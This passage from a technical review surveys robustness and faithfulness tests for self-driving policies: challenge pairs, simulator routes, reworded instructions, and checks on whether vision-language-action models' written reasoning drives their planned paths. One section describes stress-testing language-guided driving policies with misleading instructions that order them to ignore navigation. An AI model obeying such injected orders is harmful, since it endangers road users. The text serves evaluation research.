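where D is the ADE between the plans with and without the pedestrian. A plan that does not move scores 1, and a plan that moves by half a metre scores 0.37.

Alpamayo 1.5 scored 0.84, LTF 0.78, DiffusionDrive and AutoVLA 0.76, DiffusionDriveV2 0.65 and SimLingo 0.44. Only Alpamayo 1.5 reached the researchers' reference value of 0.8. This value is strict, because a single plan scores below 0.8 once it moves by 11 cm. A careful driver might well shift that much for someone standing just over a metre from the car's path, and the patch left where the pedestrian was erased can also move a plan slightly. The scores between 0.65 and 0.78 are therefore weak evidence of a fault. SimLingo's score is harder to explain this way, because it corresponds to a shift of about 0.41 m.

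Policies that were less steady in this way also tended to be riskier around pedestrians in another city. Yang and colleagues ranked the six policies by specificity on frames from Boston, and by how often they stayed at least 1.5 seconds away from pedestrians in Singapore. The two rankings had a correlation of 0.83, which is only suggestive with so few policies. Counting planned collisions with pedestrians, which requires no image editing, predicted the Singapore ranking almost as well, with a correlation of 0.81.

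### Deleting irrelevant road users

An earlier study, *Causal Agents* (Roelofs, Sun and colleagues, 2022), deleted many road users at once. It tested motion forecasting models, which use road users' recorded positions and a map to predict how they will move. Five people watched each scene from the Waymo Open Motion Dataset and marked every road user that could influence the self-driving car. The researchers treated a road user as relevant if at least one person marked it, and on average only 13% were. They then deleted all the others and ran each model again to predict the car's path.

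Each model predicts six possible paths, and its error is the ADE of the one closest to the path the car actually took. After the deletions, the average error of MultiPath++ rose only from 0.376 m to 0.395 m. But the error fell in 43% of scenes and rose in others, so the changes partly cancelled out in the average. The average absolute change was 0.141 m per scene, or 37.5% of the original average error. Across all the models, this percentage was between 25% and 38%.

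The size of the deletion explains part of this. When Roelofs and colleagues deleted only as many irrelevant road users as there were relevant ones, the error changed by an average of 0.051 m across models, compared with 0.145 m when they deleted the relevant ones. The models therefore distinguished between the two groups, but performed poorly when a busy street became almost empty. Some predictions also broke the road rules after the deletions, which suggests that the models had been using other vehicles, instead of the map, to determine where a car could drive.

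Rahimi, Luan and colleagues (2023), in *Sim-to-Real Causal Transfer*, object that deleting everyone who seems irrelevant may change the correct path. A person can affect it indirectly, by making somebody else step into the way, and several people can affect it together even if none of them does alone. To test this, they simulated pedestrians who follow fixed rules for avoiding each other, then reran each scene with some of them missing. The tracked pedestrian often moved differently when more than two "irrelevant" neighbours were missing. Roelofs and colleagues' largest deletions are therefore not reliable must-not-change pairs.

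When Rahimi and colleagues removed one neighbour at a time, the forecasting models misjudged the effect of irrelevant neighbours about ten times less than that of relevant ones. They conclude that the models are already fairly steady. However, an irrelevant neighbour has almost no true effect, so a model that ignored every neighbour would get a nearly perfect score on this part of the test. A more informative finding is that the models underestimated the influence of relevant neighbours, especially when that influence was indirect.

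### Crowds, printed children and other harmless additions

A change in the plan may have no consequences if the policy corrects it a moment later, which an open-loop test can't show. *Fail2Drive* (Gerstenecker, Geiger and Renz, 2026) therefore has policies drive 100 pairs of short routes in the CARLA simulator. Both routes in a pair have the same location, traffic and destination. The original contains either nothing special or a standard CARLA hazard, and the other adds or changes one element.

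Five of the 17 kinds of change form a category called Robustness, in which the car should continue as before:

- a crowd stands on the pavement
- an advertisement or bus stop carries a picture of a child or a red light
- objects stand on or near the road but leave the lane passable
- a construction site lies beside the road on the right
- a construction site occupies the opposite lane.

The crowds test whether a policy reacts to any pedestrian. A policy can learn this shortcut in recent versions of CARLA, where pedestrians appear only when they are part of a hazard.

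The Behaviour category requires a change in driving because its altered routes add a hazard that the originals lack: pedestrians walking in the lane, a completely blocked road, a wall across the road, or a pedestrian crossing beside a construction site. In the two Visual categories, the original routes already contain something that calls for braking or steering, and the altered routes replace it with something unfamiliar, such as an animal in place of a pedestrian. The policy should respond in broadly the same way on both routes, and it fails if it ignores the new object.

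Gerstenecker and colleagues use the harmonic mean of the driving score, which rewards progress and penalises infractions, and the share of routes completed successfully. This combined score is low if either measure is low. The table gives it for the altered routes, with the relative change from the original routes in brackets.

| Policy | Robustness | Behaviour | Visual, braking | Visual, steering |
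|---|---|---|---|---|
| TransFuser++ | 93.7 (−2.2%) | 47.2 (−43.9%) | 77.0 (−7.8%) | 40.4 (−30.6%) |
| SimLingo | 86.8 (−5.9%) | 31.2 (−64.2%) | 71.1 (−9.0%) | 45.9 (−32.2%) |
| PlanT 2.0 | 82.9 (−13.7%) | 36.7 (−59.7%) | 86.6 (−6.2%) | 36.2 (−44.4%) |
| HiP-AD | 82.3 (+4.1%) | 42.6 (−46.6%) | 70.9 (−5.6%) | 40.8 (−27.1%) |

These are the four policies that drove the original routes well. The average drop was 4.4% for Robustness and 53.6% for Behaviour. The study also tested three weaker policies, but their relative changes can mislead. For example, UniAD's score for steering around obstacles rose by 84.2%, but only from about 7 to 13 out of 100.

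Although the scores for Robustness dropped only slightly, SimLingo and PlanT 2.0 did react to the additions. Both drove about 10% slower on these routes, which barely affects the scores. When a construction site stood beside the road, SimLingo slowed down and prepared to change lanes, but usually stayed in its own lane. PlanT 2.0 swerved as though the site were in its path, and did the same for a mailbox on the centre line. It cannot have misperceived either object, because the simulator gives it the true positions of all objects.

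Slowing by 10% is not always a fault, since many drivers would do the same beside a crowd. Swerving towards other traffic to avoid a mailbox that is not in the way is much harder to defend.

In the categories that require a reaction, the policies can depend on very specific cues. PlanT 2.0 scored 100 on a route with a standard construction site and 0 when the traffic cones were missing but the large warning sign still blocked the lane. TransFuser++ fell from 33 to 0 when the warning sign was missing. SimLingo fell from 98.5 to 19.7 when pedestrians walked along the road ahead, and it hit them in 87% of runs. All four policies scored close to 100 on open routes and 0 when a wall blocked the same routes. Most of the walls carried a picture of a road, and SimLingo adjusted its plan to follow the pictured road.

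### Detours around objects that are not in the way

Driving systems built from separate modules can also swerve unnecessarily, as policies trained end to end do. *Decictor* (Cheng, Xie and colleagues, 2024) looked for such swerves in Baidu Apollo 7.0, which has separate modules for tasks such as prediction and planning. The simulator gave Apollo perfect information about its surroundings, so faulty perception could not have caused the errors.

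Their method starts with a scene in which Apollo took a path that people had judged optimal. It adds traffic cones or vehicles, keeping each one out of the areas that the car and other road users occupied at that time in the original run. To check that the original path was still usable, the researchers replayed it in the altered scenes, and the car could complete its task in 97.9% of them.

They then divide the map into squares 2 m wide and compare the sets of squares, A and B, that the two drives cross. The paths count as equivalent if

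|A ∩ B| / |A ∪ B| > 0.6.

If each drive crosses 100 squares, the two drives must share more than 75 to pass. The car can therefore leave its original squares for almost a quarter of the route without failing, which allows for ordinary wandering within a lane. The comparison ignores speed, so a car that slowed to a crawl but stayed on the same path would still pass.

A search favoured scenes in which Apollo's path, speed, acceleration or heading had already begun to differ. In four hours of testing for each of six starting scenes, it found an average of 63.9 cases in which Apollo completed its task without a collision but took a substantially different path. Random placement under the same restrictions found an average of 35.4.

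The researchers then judged whether each new path was really worse, and all agreed that it was worse in 38.7 of the 63.9 cases. The other cases include paths that a person might consider just as good. The share confirmed varied widely between scenes. The researchers confirmed all 9 cases found in simple lane following, but only 1.1 of 5.8 in the scene where the car left a road.

### Rewording the instruction

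For policies that follow written directions, a tester can keep the scene the same and change only the instructions. *ICR-Drive* (Hamid, Cui and Liang, 2026) did this with LMDrive and BEVDriver, two policies built on language models. It replayed each CARLA route with the same weather, traffic and random seed, but replaced the original instructions with four kinds of variants, eight of each kind.

Suppose the original instruction is "Proceed ahead and make a left turn." A paraphrase ("Just up ahead, take a left") or a noisy version with typing errors or capital letters leaves the correct manoeuvre unchanged. A vague version ("Make a turn up ahead") omits the direction, and a misleading version is an order to ignore the navigation and turn right.

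| Instruction | LMDrive, short routes | BEVDriver, short routes | LMDrive, full routes | BEVDriver, full routes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 70.4 | 70.2 | 35.6 | 48.9 |
| Paraphrase | 55.5 | 61.2 | 40.8 | 43.3 |
| Noise | 56.0 | 69.7 | 45.1 | 42.8 |
| Vague | 55.2 | 60.4 | 28.5 | 31.3 |
| Misleading | 36.8 | 37.7 | 31.2 | 34.7 |

The figures are driving scores out of 100. Only the paraphrases and the noise make must-not-change pairs. Hamid and colleagues also count the vague instructions as preserving the goal, but "make a turn" doesn't tell the policy to go left. The misleading instructions replace the original directions, so a policy that follows them leaves the route and loses points. Low scores in the last two rows therefore do not prove that the policy misinterpreted the instructions.

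On the short routes, paraphrasing the directions lowered LMDrive's score by 15 points. On the full routes, paraphrases and typing errors both raised its score, but its behaviour was still unsteady because directions with the same meaning led to different drives. Part of the rise may be accidental. LMDrive often failed the full routes even with the original wording, and its score rose by 9.4 points when the noisy versions came from templates but fell by 5.0 when GPT-4o wrote them.

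With paraphrased instructions on the full routes, BEVDriver completed 45% of the route on average, down from 60%. Its infraction score improved from 0.820 to 0.957, where 1 means no violations, but it had fewer opportunities to commit violations because it drove less of each route.

### Why both kinds of pair must count

A policy that never reacts passes every must-not-change test, and it also scores well if a tester reports a single average across must-change and must-not-change pairs. In Yang and colleagues' NAVSIM test, such a policy would have been right in the 82% of cases that required no reaction.

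The opposite mistake is to reward any change in the plan. A jumpy policy changes its plan on every must-change pair, so it looks responsive unless the tester also checks the direction and size of the change. Yang and colleagues note that a test that rewarded only responsiveness would rank SimLingo first, although its plans often shifted towards the pedestrian and it came dangerously close to pedestrians more often than any other policy tested.

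Evaluations should therefore report the two results separately, or pass a policy only if it gets both versions of a scene right. *Beyond Infraction Scores* (2026) applies a similar idea to gaps that a car or robot might drive through. It certifies each gap as passable or blocked, so a policy that always stops or always goes will get some gaps wrong.

It also helps to start from a scene that already requires a reaction, as the Visual pairs in *Fail2Drive* do. If a policy must brake for a pedestrian in daylight and again in the dark, it can't pass by simply driving on both times, as it could if neither scene required a reaction. It could still pass without responding to the pedestrian, though, if it brakes both times because of a crosswalk.

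Improving how a policy handles altered scenes can worsen its driving in familiar ones. *Herding End-to-End Autonomous Driving via Neuro-Symbolic Safety Guards* (2026) adds a rule-based safety guard to a learned policy called TFv6. The guard raised the success rate by 10.6 percentage points on *Fail2Drive*'s altered routes, but lowered it from 99.0% to 94.8% on Bench2Drive, where the situations were familiar to the policy.

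The guard also cut TFv6's relative loss on *Fail2Drive* from 18.4% to 9.8%. But part of that improvement came from a lower combined score on the original routes, which the published figures imply fell from about 91 to 89. A smaller relative loss therefore doesn't always mean that the policy handles the change better.

### Can training for steadiness make a policy blind?

Research on image classifiers suggests that a model can be too steady. In *Exploiting Excessive Invariance caused by Norm-Bounded Adversarial Robustness*, Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues (2019) begin with a classifier that gives the same answer for every image. It is perfectly robust in the usual sense, because no disturbance can change its answer, but it is useless. They argue that a milder form of this problem affects classifiers trained to ignore all small changes.

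Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020), in *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*, give the general argument. Let ε* be the size of the smallest change to an image x that alters its correct label. Suppose that size is a poor measure of meaning, so that some larger change leaves the label as it was. A developer who trains the classifier to keep its answer for every change up to a size ε then has two options:

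- If ε is no larger than ε*, the training gives no protection against the larger, harmless change.
- If ε is larger than ε*, the training requires the classifier to ignore a change that matters.

No choice of ε avoids both problems. A measure of a change's size that always matched how much the change alters meaning would solve them, but Tramèr and colleagues prove that building one is as hard as the classification task.

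A test of the argument used handwritten digits. Changing about 25 pixels was often enough to turn one digit into another, as judged by a panel of people. When people read an altered image as a different digit, an ordinary network gave the same answer 80% of the time. Five networks designed to resist disturbances did so only 27% to 58% of the time.

Another network had a proof that it would correctly classify at least 87% of test images of digits even if every pixel changed by up to 0.4 on a scale from 0 to 1. A researcher then altered 50 images by hand within this limit, and the network's labels agreed with people's on 12% of them. The proof was valid, but it assumed that changes within the limit never alter the correct digit.

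Driving images show the same mismatch between the size of a change and its meaning. Suppose a pedestrian covers 2,000 of the 2,073,600 pixels in a 1920 × 1080 greyscale image and changes the brightness of each by 0.5. The usual (Euclidean) distance between the images with and without the pedestrian is √2,000 × 0.5, or about 22. Brightening the whole image by only 0.016 gives a distance of √2,073,600 × 0.016, or about 23. A policy trained to keep its plan for every change up to that size would have to ignore the pedestrian as well as the slight brightening.

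But must-not-change pairs require steadiness only for particular edits, such as a darker image or a crowd on the pavement, and a policy can ignore those and still brake for a person in the road. The argument therefore gives developers a reason not to define a harmless change by its size in pixels, but it doesn't prove that a steadier policy must be less responsive. Tramèr and colleagues reduced the problem by training on digits that were slightly rotated and shifted but kept their meaning, although networks also trained to resist large disturbances still did worse than an ordinary one.

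The driving results do not show a consistent trade-off either. Two of Yang and colleagues' six policies fit the pattern. Alpamayo 1.5 had the highest specificity and almost no hazard sensitivity on the same frames, while DiffusionDriveV2 had the highest hazard sensitivity and the second-lowest specificity. But SimLingo came last on both measures, and in *Fail2Drive*, TransFuser++ had the best scores in the Robustness and Behaviour categories. These policies differ in their sensors, training data and design, so comparing them cannot isolate the effect of training for steadiness. Isolating that effect would require training the same policy with and without must-not-change pairs and testing both versions on hazards.

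## Where does the fault lie when a policy fails?

Suppose a tester places a pedestrian in the car's path and the new plan still hits the pedestrian. The policy may have failed to detect the pedestrian, detected them but wrongly inferred how the car should respond, or correctly inferred that the car should stop but planned to drive on anyway. The failed plan looks the same in all three cases, but better vision would help only in the first.

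To tell these cases apart, testers also change one thing at a time between the images and the plan. VLAs suit this because they write out their reasoning, which a tester can read, replace while keeping the images the same, or keep while changing the images. Most of the evidence comes from the Alpamayo models, in which a language model reads the camera images and writes a short explanation. A second network, the action expert, then produces the path from the images, the text and the car's recent motion.

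### Does the model detect the hazard?

In *Perceives but Doesn't Brake*, Cercola, Luo and colleagues (2026) tested whether Alpamayo 1.5 internally represents a hazard in its path. They made pairs of scenes in the CARLA simulator that differed only in whether a stationary obstacle stood in the lane, 8 to 30 m ahead. A linear classifier trained on the model's internal encoding of the images distinguished the two versions almost perfectly, with an area under the curve of 0.998, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Yet in the scenes with an obstacle, 58.1% of the model's plans ran into it.

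The classifier's success shows that the encoding contains the information, but not that the planner uses it. A classifier can also detect an object without detecting whether it is a hazard. In reconstructions of real drives, a retrained classifier could tell a vehicle from an empty road more easily than it could tell a stopped vehicle from one driving ahead, and whether the vehicle is stopped determines whether the car has to stop.

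The models' written reasoning supports the same conclusion. When Theodoridis and colleagues inserted a pedestrian into NVIDIA's scenes, both Alpamayo models usually wrote that the car should slow down or stop because of the pedestrian, but most of the plans still ended in a collision. With a stationary car in the path, Alpamayo 1.5 most often wrote that the ego vehicle should keep its distance, which would be appropriate only if the car ahead were moving. Alpamayo 2 described the car as stationary in only 24% of cases. The failures with stationary cars therefore seem to come at least partly from misjudging the scene.

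Stranger hazards may be harder to recognise. In *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Mean What They Say?*, Foutter, Cercola and colleagues (2026) used the image model Gemini 3.1 Pro to add fires, wrong-way vehicles and falling cyclists to 66 German street scenes, and to judge the driving models' responses. Alpamayo 1.5's reasoning was appropriate to the hazard in 16.9% of cases and its path in 15.4%, but only 4.6% of cases passed a joint test that required the path to follow from the reasoning. If the reasoning and the path were independent, we would expect both to be appropriate in about 2.6% of cases. The difference is one or two scenes, so the result is almost no evidence that a good explanation made a good path more likely. Foutter and colleagues treat these figures only as a rough indication, because none of the models had trained on generated images.

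### Stops that appear in the text but not in the plan

Alpamayo 1.5 recognised that a pedestrian was standing in the lane in 60% of cases and Alpamayo 2 in 56%, but seeing the person improved Alpamayo 1.5's safety more than twice as much as Alpamayo 2's. The difference came from braking. In the last half second of the four-second plan, Alpamayo 1.5 was on average 13.0 km/h slower than it would have been without the pedestrian, while Alpamayo 2 was only 7.7 km/h slower.

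A mismatch between text and plan also occurs in ordinary driving. Mayumu, Deng and Mukala (2026), in *Is VLA Reasoning Faithful?*, ran Alpamayo R1, an earlier model of the same family, three times on each of 100 recorded clips. In 37.9% of the cases where the model wrote that it would stop, its plan did not bring the car to a stop. A plan counted as stopping only if it ended below 0.5 m/s, so one that was still braking gently for a distant light would also have counted as a failure.

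They also blurred the front-camera images and covered a tenth of the picture. Text and path both changed in 83.4% of cases, which they class as faithful, and in 14.3% only the path changed. The first figure is weak evidence that text and path are linked, because changing only the random seed altered the text in 88 of the 100 clips, so the two may often have changed independently.

### Swapping the reasoning between two scenes

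To test whether the text influences the path, Theodoridis and colleagues swapped the reasoning texts within each challenge pair. The Alpamayo models first received the original images with the reasoning written for the edited scene, which included an instruction to stop for a pedestrian who was not in the picture. They also received the edited images, which showed the pedestrian, with the reasoning written for the empty road.

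They scored all the plans against the inserted object, two seconds ahead. Showing the action expert the object in the images improved safety more than giving it reasoning text written for the object. When the images did show the object, that text led to safer plans than text written for the empty road. The reasoning therefore has some effect, but it supplements the images and cannot replace them.

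A further test supplied the same sentence as the reasoning every time, so that its quality was not in doubt. An instruction to stop immediately, with the correct reason attached, raised Alpamayo 1.5's share of collision-free plans by 6.9 to 15.3 percentage points, depending on the object, but more than half of its plans still collided. For Alpamayo 2, none of the five sentences tried changed the share by more than 2.6 points. No reasoning would be better for these scenes than an order to stop, so most of the remaining collisions must have a cause other than poor reasoning.

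Theodoridis and colleagues then hid the text from the action expert in 300 unedited scenes. In these models, the stored encoding of the images does not depend on the text that follows it, so the text can affect the planned path only through the action expert's attention to the written words and the markers after them. Blocking that attention moved Alpamayo 1.5's plans by an average of 0.89 m and Alpamayo 2's by 0.55 m, a difference of 0.33 m (95% interval 0.27 to 0.40 m). Redrawing the random noise moved both models' plans by about the same amount, 0.68 and 0.69 m, so Alpamayo 2's smaller shift reflects less dependence on its own reasoning rather than greater stability overall.

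### Small shifts that add up

Nguyen, Guo and colleagues (2026) reached a more favourable conclusion about Alpamayo 1.5 in *VLADriveBench*. They replaced the model's reasoning text as it drove along an empty road in CARLA. As a check, they first took out the model's own text and put it back, which changed nothing. Text about a pedestrian then shortened the distance the model planned to travel in the next two seconds by 0.35 m, text about a car shortened it by 0.39 m, and text calling for acceleration lengthened it by 0.08 m.

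All three shifts are small, but they go in the direction the text requires. They also accumulate when the model drives, because each shortened plan leaves the ego vehicle moving more slowly when the model makes the next one. After 5.9 seconds with the text about a car, the ego vehicle had covered 20.1 m less than it otherwise would have, about a third of the route. An open-loop test that measures a single plan can therefore underestimate the reasoning's influence.

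Nguyen and colleagues regard their figures as upper limits. The Alpamayo models had trained on real images, so the unfamiliar simulated ones probably reduced the influence of vision and increased that of the text. The road was also empty, so there was no visible hazard to counteract the text.

### Editing the model's own words

Manalu and colleagues made more varied edits to the text and used two controls. The first is a paraphrase. A model might react to any change of wording, so they compute

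Δ = d(edit) − d(paraphrase),

where d is the ADE between the plan made with the altered text and the plan made with the model's own text in the same scene. Only the movement beyond what a harmless rewording causes counts as a response to meaning.

As a second control, to give a sense of scale, they blanked all the camera images and measured how far the plan moved. The table shows the results in metres, with the effect of the paraphrase subtracted from the text-edit results. DriveLM is a set of nuScenes scenes with added descriptions.

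| Model and scenes | Text deleted | Text replaced by filler | Decision rewritten | Decision negated | Decision taken from another scene | Cameras blanked |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alpamayo 1.5, NVIDIA | 0.005 | 0.098 | 0.639 | 0.600 | 0.475 | 3.28 |
| Alpamayo R1, NVIDIA | 0.219 | 0.027 | 0.483 | 0.101 | 0.070 | 3.24 |
| AutoVLA, NVIDIA | 0.667 | 0.440 | 0.261 | 0.037 | 0.112 | 2.58 |
| AutoVLA, DriveLM | 0.450 | 0.393 | 0.196 | 0.016 | 0.012 | 2.37 |
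| Orion, DriveLM | 0.178 | 0.194 | −0.018 | 0.107 | 0.022 | 2.41 |

Alpamayo 1.5 is the only model that responded clearly to all three changes of meaning. AutoVLA and Orion responded more to losing their text than to a change in its content. Reversing Orion's decision in the text had no more effect than paraphrasing it.

Even for Alpamayo 1.5, the largest effect was 19.5% of the effect of blanking the cameras. That percentage is hard to interpret, since one sentence would be expected to matter less than the camera images. The distance is more informative. The average shift was 0.64 m, whereas braking to a stop from 8 m/s can move a plan by 9.5 m. Some of the rewritten decisions called for only a slight move to one side, which a small shift would satisfy, but the low average suggests that the path seldom followed a new decision to stop.

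When Manalu and colleagues erased the object that a model had named, the model's new reasoning never treated the object as still present, so the explanations did respond to the images. But the path did not always match the newly stated manoeuvre. In one scene, Alpamayo 1.5's stated manoeuvre changed from nudging right around a stopped truck to nudging left because of another vehicle, while its paths stayed nearly the same.

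### When words and path agree

A simpler check is whether the car goes in the direction given in the unedited text. Manalu and colleagues selected the scenes in which a model's text described a move to the left or right, and checked which side the path ended on. AutoVLA's path agreed with its text in 187 of 202 scenes on DriveLM and 66 of 74 on NVIDIA's data. Alpamayo 1.5's path agreed in 71 of 155 scenes and Alpamayo R1's in 59 of 121, no better than chance.

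The result for the Alpamayo models may overstate the fault. Their stated action is often a nudge within the lane, and on a bend, following the road can take the car to the opposite side from the nudge. Mayumu and colleagues, using different rules, found that Alpamayo R1's stated nudges all matched its path. AutoVLA's paths for "left" and "right" ended 7.06 m apart at the median, which suggests that many were proper turns.

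AutoVLA's high agreement does not show that its path follows its reasoning either, because both could follow from the driving instruction the model also receives. This is likely, since the model responds only weakly to rewritten decisions.

Orion is a clearer example of a model whose text matches its driving without the text's meaning influencing it. In Nguyen and colleagues' tests, Orion's stated intention to speed up or slow down matched its driving more consistently than the Alpamayo models' did. They then took one text that had made Orion slow down and inserted it at every step of another drive. This shortened the planned path at 81.9% of steps, by 0.44 m on average. Text without a coherent meaning also shortened the path. Shuffling the words into nonsense did so at 81.4% of steps, by 0.43 m on average, and repeating the single word "depicts" shortened it by 0.85 m.

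As with challenge pairs, a pass here is weaker evidence than a failure. Foutter and colleagues point out that a model can produce text that fits its path without using that text to compute the path, so a tester who finds agreement still has to change the text and see whether the path changes.

### Can the model produce a plan that stops?

If the action expert were unable to produce a stopping plan, neither better vision nor better reasoning would help. Cercola and colleagues tested this by intervening in the way Alpamayo 1.5 generates a path. The action expert starts from random noise and turns it into a path in a series of small steps. They left the network unchanged but added a push to each step:

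xₖ₊₁ = xₖ + Δt · v(xₖ) − ηₖ · ∇E(xₖ).

Here xₖ is the partly generated path, v is the change the network outputs, and E is a penalty that grows as the path runs past a safe stopping point. The factor ηₖ sets how strongly the penalty shifts the path.

When the obstacle's exact position was supplied, the share of plans that hit it fell from 58.1% to 14.5%. All the remaining failures came from obstacles 8 m away, where a car or truck left no room to stop. The push also worked when the model drove in 24 reconstructed scenes where the vehicle ahead stopped and the ego vehicle had to brake. Without the push, the ego vehicle slowed by about 2 m/s compared with a run in which the vehicle ahead kept moving. The push reduced the number of scenes in which it hit the vehicle ahead from 13 to zero.

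Cercola and colleagues conclude that the model has the evidence and the ability to brake but does not connect them. The experiment supports the claim about ability less firmly than the claim about evidence, because the push acts directly on the path, and a strong enough push would shorten almost any path. The experiment shows that the generating process can end in a stop, but not that the action expert has learned to brake for a hazard. Retraining is a more direct test, and Theodoridis and colleagues got ReCogDrive to brake by retraining only its action head.

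The plan depends mostly on the car's own motion. Over 120 ordinary clips, removing the motion history changed how far Alpamayo 1.5 planned to drive about ten times as much as blanking the cameras did. Swapping the reasoning had the smallest effect. Vision mattered relatively more for steering. This fits the older results on ego status, but it does not prove a fault by itself, because every sound planner needs to know the car's speed.

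Another of their comparisons has a similar weakness. In 273 recorded scenes with a stationary object ahead, the planned distance correlated at 0.645 with the car's speed and at 0.009 with the distance to the object. Most of the objects were vehicles parked at the kerb, and none required braking, so even a good plan should not have depended on them. The scenes in which the car needed to brake but did not are much better evidence.

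This kind of failure can also occur in a model without a separate action expert. Cercola and colleagues also tested Senna, which states its driving decision in words and leaves the path to another system. Senna chose to slow down or stop in 12% of scenes with a hazard and in 12% of the matching scenes without one, although its descriptions often mentioned the stopped vehicle. The mismatch is between Senna's description of the scene and its decision, both of which are text.

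### Looking for the hazard among internal features

A policy without a language model produces no text that a tester could read or edit, so the tester has to examine its internal activity. *Mechanistic Interpretability for End-to-End Self-Driving* does this by training a sparse autoencoder on the internal activity of a small planner with one front camera. The autoencoder is a network that re-expresses that activity as a list of features, only a few of which are active at once. Such features are often easier to interpret than single neurons.

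They used edited scenes to find out what the features respond to, recording, for example, which ones changed when a green light turned red. Then they amplified each of the most responsive features by hand in unedited scenes and reran the planner. If a feature becomes more active when a red light appears, and the planner uses it to stop for red lights, amplifying it should make the planner brake.

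Braking changed in the expected direction in 61% of cases, compared with about 50% by chance. The correlation between a feature's response to the edit and its effect on braking was 0.172, so the response explains only about 3% of the variation in that effect. Many features, then, respond to the edit but have little effect on the plan, as in the Alpamayo models. Flawed edits could also have weakened the correlation.

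The developers also combined each of 9,000 images with three route instructions and two motion histories. The image alone accounted for 14.3% of the variation in the features, the instruction for 26.1% and the motion history for 24.0%. These shares depend on how different the chosen instructions and histories were, but they show that this planner's features, too, depend heavily on inputs other than the image.

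### Higher scores after training, weaker reactions

Training may contribute to the gap between detecting a hazard and braking for it. The developers of ReCogDrive and SimWAM released copies of their models from each stage of training, so Theodoridis and colleagues could compare the stages. Both models learned to imitate human drivers and then went through reinforcement learning, with the NAVSIM score as the reward. ReCogDrive also had an earlier stage, in which its language model trained on driving tasks and predicted paths itself.

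The table gives the safety gain, in percentage points, from seeing an object two seconds ahead. It covers the 1,762 scenes where the car was travelling below 20 km/h, because the gains at higher speeds were close to zero at every stage.

| Model and stage | NAVSIM score | Crossing pedestrian | Standing pedestrian | Stationary car |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReCogDrive, language model only | 84.1 | 2.38 | 4.99 | 10.39 |
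| ReCogDrive, imitation | 86.5 | 0.85 | 1.36 | 4.88 |
| ReCogDrive, reinforcement learning | 90.8 | 0.51 | 0.62 | 3.29 |
| SimWAM, imitation | 90.3 | 0.45 | 2.10 | 6.13 |
| SimWAM, reinforcement learning | 91.9 | 0.40 | 1.25 | 4.14 |

The benchmark score rose at every training stage, while every measured reaction fell. The largest fall came between ReCogDrive's first two stages, before reinforcement learning. The model also received a new action head at that point, so the training may not be the cause.

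Some of the drops after reinforcement learning are too small to rule out chance. For ReCogDrive, the net number of scenes made safe fell from 86 to 58 for cars, from 24 to 11 for standing pedestrians and from 15 to 9 for crossing pedestrians. Treating these as independent counts gives 95% margins on the differences of about 24, 12 and 10 scenes. For SimWAM, the numbers fell from 108 to 73, from 37 to 22 and from 8 to 7, with margins of about 26, 15 and 8. The drops for cars are therefore larger than the margins, those for standing pedestrians are about equal to them, and those for crossing pedestrians are smaller. Comparing the results scene by scene would probably narrow the margins somewhat.

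Theodoridis and colleagues suggest that further training on ordinary driving can weaken reactions that such driving rarely requires. The reward does little to preserve these reactions, since emergency stops hardly ever occur in the training scenes and unnecessary braking slows progress.

Reinforcement learning with a different reward might strengthen the link between reasoning and path. One stage of Alpamayo 1.5's training used reinforcement learning to reward agreement between the two. In Nguyen and colleagues' tests, its path responded to its text three to five times as much as Alpamayo R1's did. But they note that Alpamayo 1.5 also has a stronger language model and more training data, so the comparison cannot isolate the effect of the reward.

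Foutter and colleagues used 200 samples to compare an Alpamayo model before and after reinforcement learning. An annotator judged whether each explanation fitted the scene. The later version often planned a path closer to the human driver's even when its explanation was no better, so at least part of the improvement in its driving did not come through its reasoning.

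## Does training on challenge pairs repair the fault?

A short round of training on challenge pairs taught ReCogDrive to brake for many obstacles that it had previously driven into. Theodoridis and colleagues started from the version trained by imitation, before any reinforcement learning. The training raised the model's safety gain, averaged over all three kinds of obstacle and all four distances, from 0.5 to 41.4 percentage points, while its NAVSIM score fell only from 86.2 to 86.0.

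### How the training worked

1. They chose 1,957 scenes from NAVSIM's training recordings, which share no drives with the test scenes.
2. In each scene, they inserted a crossing pedestrian, a standing pedestrian and a stationary car, each at two of the four distances. This produced 11,742 hazardous scenes.
3. They gave every hazardous scene a harmless twin, which shows the same object 4 m to the side of the car's path. The object had to stay at least 1 m clear of the car for the whole recorded drive.
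4. No human had driven the hazardous scenes, so they constructed a braking plan for each one. For the harmless twins, and for an equal number of unedited scenes, the model learned to reproduce the human driver's path.
5. They went through this mixture three times, in 276 updates, and changed only the action head, which turns the model's encoding of the scene into a path.

The constructed plan follows the human driver's path and changes only the speed along it. If the car travels at speed v and Δs is the distance to a point 1 m short of the object, the plan brakes at

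a = min{v² / (2Δs), 8 m/s²}.

For a car at 10 m/s, an obstacle two seconds ahead is 20 m away. Δs is then 19 m, and the planned deceleration is 2.6 m/s². If the obstacle is only half a second ahead, Δs is 4 m and stopping in time would take 12.5 m/s². The planned deceleration is limited to 8 m/s², so the car still reaches the obstacle at about 4.5 m/s. Theodoridis and colleagues kept such scenes so that the model would learn to slow down as much as possible.

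Plans made without seeing the obstacle almost never avoid it, so a gain of 41.4 points still leaves more than half of the trained model's plans unsafe. Braking could have prevented about 94% of the collisions.

Training did not simply make the model more cautious everywhere. On the unedited versions of the test scenes, the distance it planned to drive fell by at least 20% after training in only 0.9% of cases. Its NAVSIM progress score fell from 80.6 to 79.3, while its collision-avoidance score rose from 98.1 to 98.7.

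The experiment also points to the action head as the source of the original fault. The language model that encodes the image stayed frozen, so its encoding must already have contained the information that the path was blocked, but the action head had not learned to use it.

### What the harmless twins prevent

If every edited image in the training set had required braking, the model could have learned to brake at any trace of editing. The harmless twins contain the same objects, drawn by the same program, but require normal driving. Traces of editing therefore don't predict the right response, and the model has to use something else, such as the object's position.

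The standing pedestrian makes the cleanest pair because only the position differs between the two versions. The stationary car makes a less clean pair because it faces the same way as the ego vehicle in the hazardous scenes, so the camera sees its rear, and the opposite way in the harmless ones. A model could partly tell the two apart by which end of the car is visible. The unedited scenes should discourage this, since ordinary traffic includes many cars seen from behind that require no emergency stop. Theodoridis and colleagues did not train a model without the twins, so their results do not show how much the twins contributed.

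### Why reward alone could not start the learning

Theodoridis and colleagues constructed the braking plans because they expected ReCogDrive's usual reinforcement learning to fail on these scenes. Its method, a variant of GRPO, samples a group of plans for one scene and gives plan i the weight

Aᵢ = (rᵢ − r̄) / σ,

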